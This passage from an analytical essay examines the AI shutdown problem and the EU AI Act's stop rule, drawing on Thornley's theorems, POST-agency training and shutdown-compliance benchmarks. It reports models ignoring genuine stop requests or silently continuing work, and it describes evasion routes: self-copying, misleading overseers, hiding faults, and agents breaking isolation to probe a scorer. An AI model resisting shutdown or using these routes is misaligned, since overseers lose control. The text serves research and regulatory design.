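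An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of these theorems' assumptions, so developers can use the assumptions as a checklist. The natural one to target is the last listed for the first theorem, since developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button. The theorems do not predict that any particular AI will resist.

Thornley expects this to be only part of a solution. The aversion may be too narrow. An agent trained not to block the button may still mislead the person who would press it, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that have no button. The aversion may also be too weak, holding during training but failing when the agent finds an unusually large gain. Nobody can currently inspect a trained model well enough to rule out either problem.

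Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the first theorem shows. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running and still shut down on request. The request is evidence that continuing may do harm, and the agent may also consider disobedience bad in itself.

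Thorstad is responding to the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people would be unable to turn it off. He argues that this claim needs further assumptions, in particular that an agent would ignore an urgent warning about a catastrophe. This is a good reply, but it is less reassuring for a provider under the Act. An agent that would heed such a warning might still send one more batch of rejections after the overseer has pressed stop, and so fail the stop rule.

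### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops completeness by training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would prefer finding five facts to finding four before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between a life that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening, however good or bad either is. In practice, it would choose between lengths at random.

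Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how its actions change the probability of being shut down at any given time. Suppose a purchasing agent may be stopped at noon or in the evening. It can work normally or spend an hour disabling the stop first:

| | Saved if stopped at noon | Saved if stopped in the evening | Chance of lasting until evening | Average saving |
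|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | €50 | €100 | 50% | €75 |
| Disable the stop first | €30 | €90 | 95% | €87 |

An ordinary agent disables the stop because doing so raises its expected savings from €75 to €87. Thornley's agent does not count the increased chance of running until evening. It adds up the savings for the two possible running times, which total €150 if it works normally and €120 if it spends an hour disabling the stop, so it works normally.

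Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained small agents and a language model in this way. The small agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays their shutdown. They repeat the same grid many times without remembering their earlier choices, and their reward falls if they keep choosing the same length of time before shutdown. With two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the longer one twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again, but about 1.11 times for choosing the shorter one. Since the agent cannot remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as many coins as it can in the time available.

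Two groups of these agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 out of 1 for choosing randomly between lengths on grids they had never seen. They also collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the coins within reach than conventionally trained agents, probably because random choice reduced overfitting (learning the training grids too closely). The language model, which answered multiple-choice questions about a grid, scored 0.96 for randomness and reached the maximum for coins. These results are encouraging for an unusual training method, but an agent with access to a company's accounts would be a much harder test.

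Thorstad's main objection is that performance suffers. An agent that could collect far more coins by delaying its shutdown does so only half the time, however many coins it would gain. For an emergency stop this is arguably desirable, because the overseer should decide how long the agent runs. It becomes a drawback when staying in operation is part of the job, as with an inspection robot that has to recharge itself.

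Another objection is that someone could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his proposal only requires the agent to behave this way.

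Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, take the opposite approach and give the AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes human control, it switches itself off instead of doing harm. The objection, based on the model by Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that gains from shutdown may manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

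*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli et al., 2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which the AI tries to satisfy human preferences and receives a shutdown instruction along with them. Non-Archimedean utilities let one aim outrank another so that no gain in the second makes up for a loss in the first. If obeying a stop instruction has that kind of priority, a warning from Soares and colleagues applies. An agent that must preserve its ability to shut down above all else might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it still can.

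### Do current systems resist?

In several experiments, leading AI models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, in some cases despite explicit instructions to allow it. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about future catastrophes, partly because clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up test of three leading models.

Newer tests on more realistic work found much lower rates of non-compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three collections of programming work, one of them drawn from recorded sessions with real developers. The models could check whether a stop request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases in the three collections. The highest rate for any model in a single collection was 11.7 per cent, and every model failed at least once.

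The rates were usually higher when the models could not check a request. Biyani and colleagues also put false stop requests into files and data that the models read during their work, where the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for the collection with the highest overall rate:

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, check available | Ignored a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a false stop, no check |
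|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check whether a stop request was genuine, the models that obeyed real stops most reliably also tended to obey false ones. The impostor in the previous section who had an agent's files deleted exploited a similar weakness. A check helps with both problems but does not guarantee obedience. In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

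Little of this behaviour looks like self-preservation. The models' stated reasons included that the request looked suspicious, that the task was important and that they had nearly finished. These explanations do not establish why a model acted as it did, but they fit the theory, which requires only a task that a stop would interrupt. When no check was available, in 77 per cent of the failures the model neither refused nor asked for a delay, so a monitor that looks for refusals would miss these cases. In most of them, the model kept working.

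A failure rate of 3.6 per cent is about what the waterworks stop described earlier would have if staff tested it every nine months. Testing and repairing that stop more often would lower its failure rate, but testing a model more often only gives a more accurate estimate of its rate. The failures are also unevenly spread, as in the developer sessions, where Qwen ignored 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1 per cent of all requests. An overseer who repeats an ignored request may therefore be ignored again.

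### Does the stop rule cover resistance?

Article 14(4)(e) does not mention systems that resist being stopped, and Perez includes the handling of resistance and evasion among the questions that such provisions leave open. The wording still covers the most important case, because overseers are not "enabled" to interrupt a system that can block the interruption. This applies whether the interruption fails because of a stuck relay or because the system planned to prevent it.

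The rule is narrower than the shutdown problem, as a comparison with Thornley's conditions shows:

| Condition | Does the stop rule require it? |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down when someone presses the button | Yes |
| It does not try to prevent the pressing | Only as far as an attempt could succeed |
| It does not try to cause the pressing | No, though other articles apply if the attempt creates a risk |
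| It otherwise pursues its goals competently | No, though Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy |

A provider can therefore comply without solving the shutdown problem. It has to show that overseers can stop its particular system, but it doesn't have to rule out every reason the system might have to avoid being stopped.

Recital 73 supports this reading. It says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to the human operator. A "stopped" marker that the AI can read but not change is such a constraint. Training a model to obey stop messages does not create one, because the model may still disobey, as the figures above show. The recital is the Act's clearest reference to an AI that might work against its own controls. Recitals are not binding, but courts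 use them to interpret the articles.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Now that there are published figures on how often named models fail to stop, a provider that builds a high-risk agent on a language model will struggle to argue that this risk was unforeseeable. A provider of a small program that only scores applications could still reasonably leave it out of the analysis.

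The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) addresses the subject more directly. This voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the Act. For the most advanced models, it treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess, including the risk that people can no longer reliably shut a model down.

The code does not fill the gap in Article 14, because the code applies to models and the stop rule applies to high-risk systems. A small company that builds a hiring agent on someone else's model has to provide a stop even if the model's developer never signed the code. Article 14 does not require a stop for a powerful model that nobody uses in a high-risk system, even if its developer has found a serious risk of losing control of it.

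Thornley himself, in an online exchange about the Act, called Article 14 a good provision and agreed that it could be more specific.

### Is an external stop enough?

One view is that an agent's reasons for avoiding a stop hardly matter if the stop mechanism is outside the agent. If the orchestrator (the program that carries out the model's requests) stops doing so, or someone withdraws the agent's passwords, the model can't continue, however strongly its training favours finishing the task. Safety engineers keep AI they cannot verify out of the safety function for the same reason.

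On the opposing view, such a stop works only until the agent can anticipate it. A system that knows about the stop can act before anyone uses it, for example by copying itself to another server. Perez writes that a sufficiently capable system can get around an interruption. Soares and colleagues add that it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because it may find a gap that its designers missed.

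The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, described in the previous section, supports both views. Perez adds that about 1,200 agents in that test were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but they set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Independent investigators concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how an automated scorer worked, so this was not resistance to shutdown. The agents did get past the barriers around them, and an external stop relies on similar barriers, but Hugging Face was still able to stop them from outside.

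How well an external stop works depends on what the agent does:

| What the agent might do | Does an external stop help? |
|---|---|
| Ignore a typed request to stop | Yes, fully |
| Change the "stopped" marker or restart itself | Yes, if it has no write access to the marker or the scheduler |
| Start copies on other companies' computers | Only if its network access and passwords did not allow this beforehand |
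| Hide a fault so that nobody sees a reason to stop it | No, the overseer needs records that the agent cannot alter |
| Persuade the overseer not to press the button | No, but automatic limits can stop it without the overseer |

The last two rows are the strongest argument against relying on an external stop alone, because in both cases nobody presses the button. Article 14(4)(e) does not address such cases, but the monitoring requirement in Article 14(4)(a) partly does.

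For most systems on the Annex III list, the first view is more convincing. Software that ranks applications does not need administrator rights or the ability to start programs elsewhere, so its provider can withhold both. The second view becomes more convincing as an agent gains broader access and runs for longer without supervision. Training such an agent not to resist being stopped is a useful second safeguard, because the external stop then has to overcome resistance less often.

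Providers can test the external stop without knowing the model's motives. They can replace the model with a simple program that ignores every stop message, keeps requesting new actions and tries to restart itself. They then press the stop button. If the program can keep the system running, the stop depends on the model's cooperation. The Commission's future guidelines on Article 14 could require this test in a sentence or two, which would make the rule more specific without waiting for a solution to the shutdown problem. A model could still find a way around the stop that nobody thought to include in the program, so the provider should also restrict in advance what the agent can reach.
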